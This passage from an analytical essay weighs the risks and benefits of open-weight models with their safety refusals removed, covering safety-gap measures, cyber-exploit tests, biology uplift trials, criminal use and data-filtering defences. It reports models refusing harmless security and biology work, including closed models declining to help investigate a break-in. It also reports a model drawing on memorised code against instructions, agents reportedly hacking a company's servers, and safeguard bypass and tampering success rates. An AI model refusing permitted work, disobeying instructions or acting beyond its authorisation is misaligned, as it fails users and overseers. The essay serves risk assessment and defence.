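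The company says the original model's reasoning and coding abilities carry over unchanged. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. Across six small models, scores on general tests fell by an average of 2.2% after one kind of removal and 13.4% after another. Errors on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, rose by 3.6 and 8.9 percentage points. None of the tests covered fiction.

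In SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, the company's co-founder, Devon, defends the service by saying he wants defenders to "move as fast as possible" by modelling what bad actors do. Defenders do run into refusals. Anthropic's customers complained in June that its Fable 5 model turned down harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that when OpenAI's agents hacked the site's servers, advanced closed models refused to help investigate because they misidentified the work as an attack. Hugging Face used Chinese open-weight models instead.

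Jernite argued that people shouldn't equate refusal-removed models with harmful ones, but the models that helped in his account were open-weight, and he didn't say that anyone had altered them. The case is good evidence that defenders need models that refuse less, but much weaker evidence that they need models with refusals removed. Some security firms told reporters that the altered models are useful for advanced testing, while others prefer to train existing models further for that work.

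Critics mostly worry about who else will use these models. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compares them to "sociopaths" and expects people to use them for harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, finds it alarming that American companies can sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. The investor Ejaaz Amahadeen predicts a grey market in similar services.

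Devon's defence depends on the customers being defenders, and the company can't yet be confident of that because it has no robust identity checks. This problem is easier to fix than it would be with a downloaded model, because the company runs the model on its own servers. With good checks, it could give a penetration tester the help that other models refuse, and turn away a stranger with no employer and a list of hospital networks.

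## What harm follows when safety tuning is removed

A model without safety tuning contributes to an attack on a hospital network only if it agrees to help, the help works, and the user carries out the attack. Researchers have measured many times how often such models agree, but they have tested less often whether the help works and have documented very few victims.

Compliance, usefulness and actual harm are different grades of evidence, and people often present one as another. An altered model that complies with 95% of requests about weapons may still give wrong answers, and even correct answers cause harm only if someone acts on them.

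It's also harder to trace a victim to a local model. A company that hosts a chatbot can search its records for attacks and publish what it finds. Nobody can do that for a model on a private computer, so a lack of documented cases is weaker evidence of safety for local models than for ChatGPT.

### The safety gap and marginal risk

The safety gap is the difference in usable dangerous capability between a model with safeguards and the same model without them. Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools, such as a search engine, a textbook or a different model.

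A model's safety gap doesn't determine its marginal risk. A model that explains how to pick a lock only after someone removes its refusals has a safety gap but adds almost no marginal risk, because library books explain lock-picking too. By contrast, a very capable model might add a lot of risk even though it has no safety gap, because its developer never taught it to refuse.

Marginal risk also depends on who is releasing what. A developer about to publish a new model's weights should compare the world with those weights to the world without them. Someone uploading the fortieth altered copy of an old model adds much less risk, because people can already download the others.

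### Accuracy multiplied by compliance

The research organisation FAR.AI has published the most explicit measure of the safety gap. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, score a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" like this:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on dangerous subjects × rate of compliance with dangerous requests

Suppose a model answers 70% of test questions correctly and complies with 10% of dangerous requests. Multiplying the two rates gives a score of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. If someone removes the model's refusals and compliance rises to 95%, the score becomes 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. The safety gap is the difference between the scores, 0.595, which comes entirely from higher compliance because the model has learned nothing new.

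Ideally, testers would send models realistic dangerous requests and compare the answers with those of experts. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test, and publishing one could help attackers, so they measured accuracy and compliance separately. For accuracy, they used nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cyber security, which are mostly harmless but serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They counted whichever of the four options the model rated most probable as its answer, so even a model that would normally refuse got a score. For compliance, they had one language model write 1,111 dangerous questions and another judge whether each answer was a refusal.

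The tests used Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. Accuracy in biology rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the altered ones complied with up to 95%. One original model, with 70 billion weights, was much more compliant than the rest. The other originals scored below 0.05 at every size, but the altered models scored higher the larger they were, so the safety gap grew with size. A family of Qwen models showed the same pattern.

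The formula probably understates how much size matters. Random guessing gets 25% on questions with four options, so some of a 55% score is luck. After correcting for lucky guesses, the smallest model scores about 40% and the largest about 80%.

Dangerous projects also tend to have many steps. Suppose a project has ten steps, and the person following the model's advice can't tell when it's wrong. A model that gets each step right 55% of the time will get all ten right about once in 400 attempts, and one that gets each right 85% of the time will do so about once in five. These figures are only an illustration, since real mistakes aren't independent and some can be fixed. But they show why a weak model without refusals adds little risk to a difficult project, while a strong one can add a lot.

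A weak uncensored model can still help an attacker who combines it with a better one. Sokhansanj cites a demonstration in which researchers used an uncensored model to write basic malware, then refined the malware with a more capable system that still had its safety tuning.

The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in the measure. The score is too high if models know less about dangerous questions than about the harmless ones in the test. The researchers tested only two model families, both now old, and neither had safeguards built to resist tampering. Their shorter account, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), adds that the method might need adapting for base models.

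Developers seldom published this kind of comparison. Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed, which is how an attacker would use them. They also cite earlier work showing that further training on harmless examples can accidentally weaken refusals. A novelist who trains a model on her own chapters could therefore make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

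### Cyber attacks

The best evidence that a downloadable model can give effective help comes from cyber security. In September 2026, Anthropic published tests comparing GLM-5.3, the Chinese open-weight model that Abliteration.ai sells in an altered version, with Claude Mythos Preview (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic had limited the release of Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability.

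The ExploitBench test asks a model to write exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, for 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. A difference of six could easily be chance. On a harder test of Anthropic's own, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks, Mythos Preview in 6%, and the open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in none, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

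GLM-5.3 also worked alongside human researchers. In one session it found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a computer whose user visited a malicious page. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from two flaws that were already public. Kumari reports that this took the model eight hours and a person 20 minutes, and cost $20.40. All of this happened on isolated machines.

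Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so its alarm about an open one deserves some suspicion. Anthropic is also considering a stock market listing, as Tom's Hardware points out. But outside testers broadly agree with Anthropic about the model's ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

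Irregular tested GLM-5.3 by planting flaws in open-source code and asking the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training, and it kept doing so when told not to. Its scores may therefore exaggerate how well it finds new flaws. The same doubt applies to ExploitBench, because Chrome's old flaws are also public, but not to the session that found previously unknown flaws. The distinction matters less to an attacker, because a remembered exploit works just as well on a computer that nobody has updated.

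### How much the refusals were stopping

It is less clear how much of this danger comes from removing refusals. The official GLM-5.3 refuses plainly worded harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models do, according to Tom's Hardware. After Anthropic's researchers removed the refusals, it refused only 6% of the time. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that the altered model complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. For plainly worded requests, then, removing refusals makes GLM-5.3 much less safe.

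But Irregular also used the official version, which refused none of the 13 attacks. A long exercise in a simulated network presumably looks more like legitimate security testing than a request for ransomware does. Tom's Hardware reports that Fasano and colleagues also got past the official model's safeguards without altering the weights, 64% of the time with one method and 92% with another. Other open-weight models behaved similarly. In a joint British and American test, Kimi K3 helped with offensive operations "without pushback", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

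Releasing the weights gives a competent attacker much of what he can gain from GLM-5.3, and removing the refusals mostly saves him trouble. Removing them matters more for someone who can only ask bluntly, because he might give up after a refusal, and a free altered copy means he doesn't have to.

Better refusals wouldn't necessarily change this, since users can undo them. NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, makes this point about the earlier GLM-5.2, even though it thought that model might resist manipulation better than other Chinese open-weight models.

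The full GLM-5.3 is also too big for a home computer. Tom's Hardware says that running an altered version at a workable speed would take an enormous amount of computing power. Someone with only a laptop therefore can't do it, at least for now, but a criminal group that can rent the hardware could.

### Four to seven months to prepare

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has estimated how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones at hacking. During that interval, defenders with access to the best closed models can fix flaws. After that, attackers may have the same abilities with nobody watching them.

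AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those requiring a decade of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months earlier.

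AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI is less confident in the network result because it has fewer exercises of this kind.

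At advertised prices, one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, compared with $46 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek's open-weight model. For the price of one Claude run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model, although it didn't get as far.

Open-weight models can be only months behind closed ones and still be much less capable, especially just after the closed models have jumped ahead. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, according to NIST, while The Decoder reports an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its July figures whether open-weight models would repeat the leap that Mythos Preview made in April. GLM-5.3, released in August, nearly matched Mythos Preview's count of complete exploits, a lag of about four months by that one measure.

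AISI's results show that the models can help an attacker. But the simulated networks had no staff trying to remove the attacker and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-defended company would be a harder target.

### Biological weapons

On written biology tests, models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. FAR.AI's results show that altered models will also answer dangerous questions. But growing a virus takes practical skill, so a novice can still contaminate the culture even with excellent written advice.

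In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether the advice helps by running a randomised trial with 153 novices. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from genetic material. About half could use language models, and the rest relied on the internet. The primary result was null. About four people with models (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with about five people without them (6.6%).

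In the secondary results, people who had models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The most notable difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. A later analysis pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that models made success less likely.

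This trial comes closer to measuring marginal risk than anything else discussed here, because the comparison group had the internet. It's good evidence that a chatbot in 2025 couldn't turn a beginner into a virologist, but much weaker evidence that models don't help at all. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, and it didn't cover trained biologists who are stuck on one difficult step. Models have also improved a lot since. Hong and colleagues didn't compare altered models with their originals, so their results don't show how much difference the refusals make.

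No publicly known biological attack has depended on a model with its refusals removed. But one successful attack could kill so many people that a small increase in the chance of one would matter more than a similar increase in the chance of a scam.

### Abuse material and harassment

FAR.AI's formula doesn't suit child sexual abuse material, and the argument that weak models add little risk fails there too. A story doesn't need to be accurate, so a small model can produce one about as readily as a large model, and the material exists as soon as the model complies.

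*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, reports that people have built these models into applications for erotic role-play, some of it involving children. This goes beyond laboratory evidence that a model will comply, because the applications were made for others to use, but it doesn't show how many people were harmed. The text clearly has a victim if it is about a real child or if an adult uses it to groom one. People disagree about whether text about an invented child leads anyone to abuse a real one.

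Harassment doesn't take much capability either. A bully who wants fifty cruel messages about a classmate needs only a model that will write them, and a home computer can run one. Nobody knows how often people use altered language models for this. Abuse involving images is better documented. Stokel-Walker's outlet, Transformer, reported in June that Hugging Face hosted tools for making fake nude images of senior American political figures. Sokhansanj says that people alter image generators and run them at home much more often than language models, because image generators are far smaller. Such images harm the people in them, but they are weak evidence of what happens when someone removes a chatbot's refusals.

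### Disinformation

Sokhansanj tested selected models on unsafe prompts about election disinformation, criminal instruction and evading regulations. The unmodified models complied with 18.8% of them and the modified ones with an average of 74.1%. Some modified models with 14 billion weights complied at least as often as ones with 70 billion. This is consistent with FAR.AI's finding that the safety gap grows with model size, because Sokhansanj measured compliance and the growth FAR.AI saw came mostly from accuracy. A small model may comply as often as a large one but write lower-quality propaganda.

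A model's compliance also doesn't show that anyone would believe what it writes. The evidence on persuasion comes from models in general. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI persuaded people better than champion debaters did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These results suggest that a capable model could be useful to a propagandist. But participants in an experiment have agreed to take part, whereas most people scroll past a stranger's post about an election.

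Removing the refusals probably adds less here than the jump from 18.8% to 74.1% suggests. Ordinary models already write one-sided political posts, and Grok 4 wrote every post in The Future of Free Speech's 2025 test. A propagandist can do a lot with opinions and selective facts, and he needs an altered model mainly for things that ordinary models refuse, such as a false notice telling voters that the polling station has moved. Such a notice takes little skill to write, so the altered model saves him only some time, unless he wants thousands of versions in different languages.

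Running the model locally may matter more than removing its refusals, because no company can then notice that one user has requested 10,000 posts, each in the voice of a different voter.

### Users who harm themselves

A chatbot can also hurt the person using it. Sokhansanj's review mentions chatbots that worsened people's delusions or gave detailed instructions for self-harm, as well as allegations that long use ended in suicide. These allegations concern actual deaths, unlike the evidence on biological weapons. But the best-known lawsuits are about commercial chatbots that had safety tuning, and it's hard to establish what part a chatbot played in a death.

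Removing safety tuning would probably make such cases worse. A model with no refusals may list methods of suicide when the user insists, as a small Dolphin model did for 404 Media's reporter, and if it runs locally, no company can notice that the user is in trouble. Capability matters little, because even a mediocre model can agree with a delusion. But far fewer people use altered local models than use ChatGPT, and those who set one up may differ from those most at risk. No study has compared how vulnerable people fare with altered and ordinary models, and it's hard to see how anyone could run one ethically.

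### What criminals have done with uncensored models

Lin and colleagues tried to find out who uses uncensored models and for what. They started with 1,218 models they had labelled uncensored and traced which other models shared their training data or descended from them. Their program classed 11,598 of 17,104 models on Hugging Face as uncensored. They checked 84 of these at random and confirmed that all were uncensored.

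This count includes models that never had safeguards as well as models that had them removed. The most downloaded one, with over 19 million downloads, is a Mistral base model that never had any safety tuning. Many of the people who downloaded it must have wanted a starting point for their own training.

The team searched directories of AI tools and identified 52 web applications, out of 188, that ran on uncensored models. One of them, the role-play service Muah.AI, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. Another 229 applications were on GitHub, most of which offered uncensored chat.

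The researchers also read three underground forums and found 32 listings about uncensored models. Forum members mostly wanted them for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members taught beginners how to build cheap substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT, two chatbots sold to criminals. This is good evidence that some criminals want these models and help each other use them.

Calling all of this cybercrime overstates it, though. Lin and colleagues count sexual role-play and sexual storytelling among the four "cybercriminal activities" they study, alongside hacking and malicious code. Much of that role-play is presumably lawful fiction about adults, which is what some defenders of unconstrained models want to write. The count of 32 listings is also small, although people planning crimes have reason not to advertise their tools.

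Documented attacks mostly involve closed models. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security commentator Joshua Saxe cites Anthropic's own reports of criminals and spies who used Claude to do much of the work of breaking into networks. The AI worm that Raffel describes, which apparently uses a mediocre local model, is a rare exception. Stokel-Walker found an altered GLM-5.3 whose makers claim that it produced working ransomware in their tests, but their claim isn't evidence that anyone has used it on a victim.

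### Information that people can find elsewhere

Defenders of altered models often reply that the information is available anyway. This argument is most convincing when the user wants facts and the model is weak, as with Hartford's early models. It also has some support in biology, where Hong and colleagues found that novices with the internet did about as well as novices with models. It would be rash to assume the same of much stronger models, which might help someone choose among the many bad instructions online or work out why an experiment failed.

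The reply is much less convincing for hacking, because a model can now carry out an attack as well as explain it. GLM-5.3-Flash turned two publicly known flaws into a working exploit overnight for about $20, a job that normally takes a skilled person. Saxe argues that no single task holds most criminals back, so the big change would come from private AI that helps with many tasks at once. One criminal could then supervise a team of hacking agents as they break into a network and spread through it.

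Disinformation falls somewhere in between, since a propagandist could always hire writers but now needs fewer of them. The reply that the information is already available elsewhere mostly doesn't apply to abuse material and encouragement to self-harm. A man who uses a model to write sexual stories about a neighbour's child isn't looking anything up, and a lonely person whose delusions a chatbot keeps confirming may get no new information from it.

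### Misuse of closed models

Closed models' safeguards fail too. Stokel-Walker himself reported in October that Claude would tell people how to manipulate an election. If a criminal can get the same help from a closed model, an altered open model adds less risk than it seems to.

This reply is strong when the concern is political persuasion or harm to vulnerable users. Commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT have a far larger audience than models with their safety tuning removed, and they write persuasive text readily, so they probably account for most of both harms today. They are the better place to start for anyone worried mainly about those harms.

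This argument is only half right for hacking. Saxe can cite Anthropic's reports because Anthropic could see what its customers were doing. A company that finds an attack can close the account, repair the safeguard and warn the victims. AISI points out that developers permanently lose these options once they publish the weights. Fasano and colleagues say the attacks that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against safeguarded Claude models, though Anthropic was testing its own product. For abuse material, gaps in one company's safeguards are a poor argument for a model without any.

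### What defenders need

Security professionals who test their clients' systems need models that will attack those systems. Fasano and colleagues concede that GLM-5.3's abilities can also benefit defenders. Weidmann told Stokel-Walker that removing a model's refusals "turns a model into an answering machine", and he thinks it doesn't follow that people will use it for crime. Hugging Face had trouble with closed models that wouldn't help it investigate a break-in, which shows that refusals can hurt defenders when they most need help.

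The best evidence of what defenders gain comes from a closed model. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 more briefly, letting chosen security partners use it while holding back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In both cases defenders got a capable model before the public did. This supports giving defenders models that refuse less, but it doesn't show that they need altered copies that everybody else can download.

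Small organisations have a better case for open weights. A charity's only technician is unlikely to be on Anthropic's list of partners, and she may not be allowed to send the charity's data to an outside company. A free local model that will test the charity's own website could be her only practical option.

Lawfare makes a more pessimistic case for concentrating on defence. It calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a Mythos-class model on their desk. That's probably right in the long run, if open-weight models keep catching up within months. But delay is still valuable, because defenders must find a flaw, write a fix and persuade everyone to install it, while an attacker needs only one computer that hasn't been updated.

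The defenders' argument is weaker outside cyber security. Biologists are right to complain when a model refuses harmless questions, and a company that filters abuse material may need examples to train its filter. But both could get what they need from a supplier that knows who they are.

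## Whether variety and openness can be kept without the dangers

A novelist working at home shouldn't need a vetted supplier to write a murder scene. Developers can probably work on dullness and safety separately, because tuning makes even poems about coffee less varied, and no safety rule covers those. Much of the dispute assumes instead that developers have to choose between a bland model that refuses too much and a dangerous one that refuses nothing, which would be true if the same training made a model both safe and dull.

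### Limits on taste and limits on capability

Some limits concern opinion and taste, such as a rule against cruelty, obscenity or one side of a political argument. Others concern a few dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone grow a lethal virus. A developer can enforce the second kind by training the model to refuse or by never teaching it the relevant knowledge. The drawbacks below are inferred from what each person needs.

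| | Novelist | Essayist | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses offensive themes and disputed opinions | Loses murderers, bigots and sex scenes | Loses one side of many arguments | Loses very little, since virology is neither rude nor partisan |
| The model refuses a short list of dangerous requests | Loses a working recipe that the scene didn't need | Loses almost nothing | Has to remove the refusals or find a copy without them |
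| The developer leaves hazardous material out of the training data | Gets a vaguer laboratory scene | Gets a weaker essay on, say, the regulation of virus research | Has to find the material and teach it to the model |

A novelist's laboratory scene only has to convince readers, most of whom couldn't tell a real protocol from an invented one, but an attacker needs a protocol that works. Limiting accurate dangerous detail therefore hinders the attacker much more than the novelist, while limiting dark themes mainly hinders the novelist. The limit on detail is harder on an essayist, because someone arguing about dangerous research may need to understand it.

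### Two models writing one story

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, measured the trade-off between a base model's variety and a tuned model's quality, using a small Llama 3 model. Out of ten answers to the same request, the base model gave about eight distinct ones and the tuned model fewer than three. But the base model scored 1.28 for quality and the tuned model 7.62, as rated by a separate model.

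Their method has the two models write one text together, switching between them as they go. The best version works like this:

1. Both models read the request and the text so far, and each assigns probabilities to the next token.
2. If the tuned model's favourite is a punctuation mark or a piece of formatting, the tuned model writes it.
3. Otherwise, a simple rule checks how sure the base model is. If its favourite token has a probability below a chosen threshold, the base model writes the next token. If not, the tuned model does.
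4. The new token joins the text, and the process starts again. The models can only swap at the end of a word.

Suppose the text so far is "The murderer was a" and the threshold is 0.4. The base model's most likely next word might be "retired", with a probability of only 0.1. That is below the threshold, a sign that many continuations are plausible, so the base model chooses the next word, perhaps "beekeeper". A few words later the sentence has only one sensible ending, and the tuned model writes it. A higher threshold lets the base model choose more often, so a writer could raise it for more variety or lower it for more polish. In practice the base model contributes most near the start of a text, when the characters and setting are still undecided.

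Wang and colleagues report that the collaborating pair achieved an average joint gain in diversity and quality of 21.3% over the strongest rival methods that also leave the weights unchanged. They compared all the methods on 22 pairings of a diversity measure with a quality measure, and calculated the share of the best available trade-offs that each method supplied. Overall, though, the tuned model alone supplied more of them than the pair, 39.0% to 32.7%. The pair led only on measures of meaning, by 40.5% to 29.2%. Wang and colleagues explain that the tuned model at a high temperature produces long, poor text that counts as varied because its wording is unusual. The explanation is fair, and a novelist should care more about meaning anyway.

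The human ratings are more encouraging. Four expert raters gave the pair 4.04 out of 5 for quality on one set of requests, against 2.83 for the tuned model alone, and judged the pair more creative 79.6% of the time. The pair's advantage was smaller on a second set, drawn from real conversations, where it scored 3.83 against 3.44 for quality and the raters judged it more creative 61.8% of the time. But there were only four raters, and they agreed only modestly about which answers were more varied. It's also odd that they saw such a large gap in quality when the automatic scores were nearly equal.

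Stories by the pair also had more varied turning points and emotional arcs. However, that test measured quality by how predictable the text was to the tuned model, which is a strange way to judge fiction. And the pair still repeats itself a lot. In a test with a larger Llama model, only 15% of comparisons between answers fell in the range that counted as genuinely different, up from 8% with the better of two ordinary settings.

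The base model seems to be essential, because almost all of the benefit disappeared when Wang and colleagues paired two tuned models instead. So the method depends on developers publishing their base models, which Alibaba didn't do for Qwen 3 32B. It also needs enough memory for two models, whereas asking an ordinary assistant for a long list of ideas needs nothing extra.

This method doesn't require removing any refusals, but it isn't necessarily safe, because the base model never learned to refuse and has the most influence at the start of an answer. Wang and colleagues used 13 measures of diversity and quality, but none of refusals. They acknowledge that greater diversity might amplify harmful output, and recommend using the method with content filters, which a local user can switch off. Before calling the method a safe alternative, researchers should test how often the pair refuses dangerous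 requests that the tuned model would turn down.

### Rewarding variety during training

A developer can also train variety into a single model. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each answer separately, so the model can earn a high score every time with the same good story. Newer methods generate a group of answers to each request and reward each answer partly for differing from the others.

One such method, which *Creative Priming* (2026) uses as a point of comparison, multiplies the two scores:

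reward = quality × diversity

Multiplying the quality score by the diversity score stops the model from earning a good reward with only one of them. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. A polished cliché with 0.9 for quality and 0.1 for diversity earns 0.09. A strange but decent story with 0.7 and 0.6 earns 0.42, and gibberish with 0.05 and 1 earns 0.05. If the developer added the scores instead, the gibberish would earn 1.05 and the cliché only 1. An optional third factor rewards distance from a reference set of answers.

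Other developers start earlier in training. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes training a model further on varied creative writing, restoring its ability to follow instructions, and then using reinforcement learning to encourage variety. Too much instruction training in the second step would presumably make the writing uniform again, so developers have to choose the amount carefully.

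The gains so far look modest. *RISE-RL* (2026) reports 5.8% more diversity than the small Qwen model it started from, with six answers per request, and better writing on all five quality measures. A simpler method that rewarded answers for meeting written criteria made the writing's coherence and style worse.

Novelists are a small market, but developers have other reasons to want variety. A model that tries many approaches to a maths problem gives reinforcement learning a wider range of attempts to learn from. In *CreativeInstruct* (2026), a model first tuned for quality, creativity and diversity together did better after maths training than one first given ordinary instruction tuning. If this holds for larger models, companies may make their models' output more varied for their own benefit.

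These methods change the weights, and Wang and colleagues warn that this can make a model less safe. Even extra training on harmless data sometimes weakens refusals. A developer who trains for variety should retest the model's refusals afterwards, and perhaps repeat some of the safety tuning.

### A short list of refusals

A more varied model may still refuse to write the essayist's case. Developers can address this by tuning the model to answer controversial questions and refuse only a short list of dangerous requests.

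Preference tuning can teach a model fairly directly which requests to refuse. The developer marks an essay arguing against immigration as better than a refusal, and a refusal as better than instructions for making nerve gas. Borderline requests are harder, such as one for a scene in which a chemist poisons a rival. The developer should mark a complete, frightening scene without a usable recipe as better than both a refusal and a scene that includes the recipe.

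Meta's Llama 4 answered nearly all the political prompts in The Future of Free Speech's test, and the official GLM-5.3 refuses plainly worded harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models do. These are different models in different tests, so the results don't show that one model can both answer political prompts and refuse harmful requests. A useful study would ask the same model for political essays, dark fiction and dangerous technical information, and report all three refusal rates together.

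Someone still has to write the list, and some entries will be contentious. Almost everybody would include nerve gas. Security testers would object to a broad entry on hacking, and a developer in Beijing might add the Tiananmen Square protests. Publishing a short list at least lets people see what they are arguing about.

Narrow refusals are no harder to remove than broad ones, but they may reduce demand for altered models, because a writer whose model will write a murder scene has less reason to look for another. Attackers' reasons for wanting an altered model don't change, and the risk they pose depends more on whether the model can provide useful information once its refusals are removed.

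### Leaving the knowledge out

Someone who reverses a model's safety tuning can recover the hazardous knowledge it suppressed without teaching the model anything new. If the developer removes hazardous material from the data before training, the model has much less of this knowledge to recover, and an attacker has to teach it the subject.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. They built a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats and flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. In the strictest version, they discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the total. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to keep some of the harmless ones during the last stage of training. The filtering took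 less than 1% as much computing as the training.

The researchers measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, while random guessing should get 25%. So they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and ran a second test in which the model couldn't compare the options. On the second test, the filtered models scored about the same as random guessing, and their general knowledge didn't noticeably suffer.

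The filtered models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, over ten times as much as earlier defences had survived. Training on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either. This gives filtering an advantage over refusals for a novelist who trains a model on her own chapters, since she won't restore a dangerous capability by accident.

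Casper, one of the lead researchers, calls the result a proof of concept. The models were much weaker than other open-weight models of their size, and biology questions are a poor proxy for whether someone could build a weapon. The filter also removed a lot of harmless science. The filtered models could still answer a question when the researchers supplied a document containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the document can also read it. That's true, but a good model might explain a paper that its reader doesn't understand. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a large model that wasn't trained on a subject uses such documents as well as one that was.

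Ten thousand steps isn't much in absolute terms. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing needed to undo this safeguard would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think getting the text is the bigger obstacle. They note that their harmless dataset and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and that a dangerous collection might take rarer expertise. Someone able to assemble one may not need much help from the model.

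### What the 2026 experiments add

Later experiments mostly agree that filtering works better as models grow, but they disagree about how long it lasts.

Filtering out whole documents misses short passages on a subject in otherwise harmless pages, and models can learn from those passages. An early OpenAI model learned basic French from phrases scattered through English text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens from the training data, using medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the model did as well as an ordinary one trained with about 1/30 of the compute.

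They also addressed the worry that a model may have to understand a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse only the requests about it. But their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did. Combining filtering with refusal training is attractive because the refusals would stop casual requests, and the missing knowledge would limit what an attacker gained by removing them.

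*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) added a step to filtering out medical documents. Once every 50 training steps, it used some of the removed documents to adjust the weights so that the model became worse at predicting medical text. With the largest model, of about 1 billion weights, an attacker needed roughly 20 times as much medical text to restore the lost ability as with filtering alone. But the amount rose only from 0.1 million tokens to 2.1 million, which is still tiny. The model also got somewhat worse at biology. With more training, its scores on medical questions ended up about the same as those of a model whose developer had removed single tokens.

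Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, got a more discouraging result with protein models. These models learn from protein sequences instead of prose, and biologists use them to predict things like the effect of a mutation. The researchers left viral proteins out of the training data, which made the models worse on viruses and hardly affected their other work. Larger models lost more of their ability on viruses and cost more to restore, but restoring even the largest, with 3 billion weights, took only about $80 of computing. The missing sequences came from a public database, so an attacker here wouldn't face the shortage of data that O'Brien and colleagues are counting on.

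Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) directly challenge the original result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They report that the measured advantage of the *Deep Ignorance* models can disappear or even reverse, though their test runs were far shorter than the original ones.

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data is probably still worth doing. It's cheap, it affects most writers very little, and a user who only removes the refusals gets a model with less of that knowledge. But it's a poor reason to release a model that would be catastrophic with the knowledge restored, because a group with modest funds and the right data could restore it.

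Filtering doesn't always work. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which one version of it was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. They can't say exactly why some filters succeed and others fail, partly because developers often don't disclose how much data they removed. It's also unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need much stricter filters.

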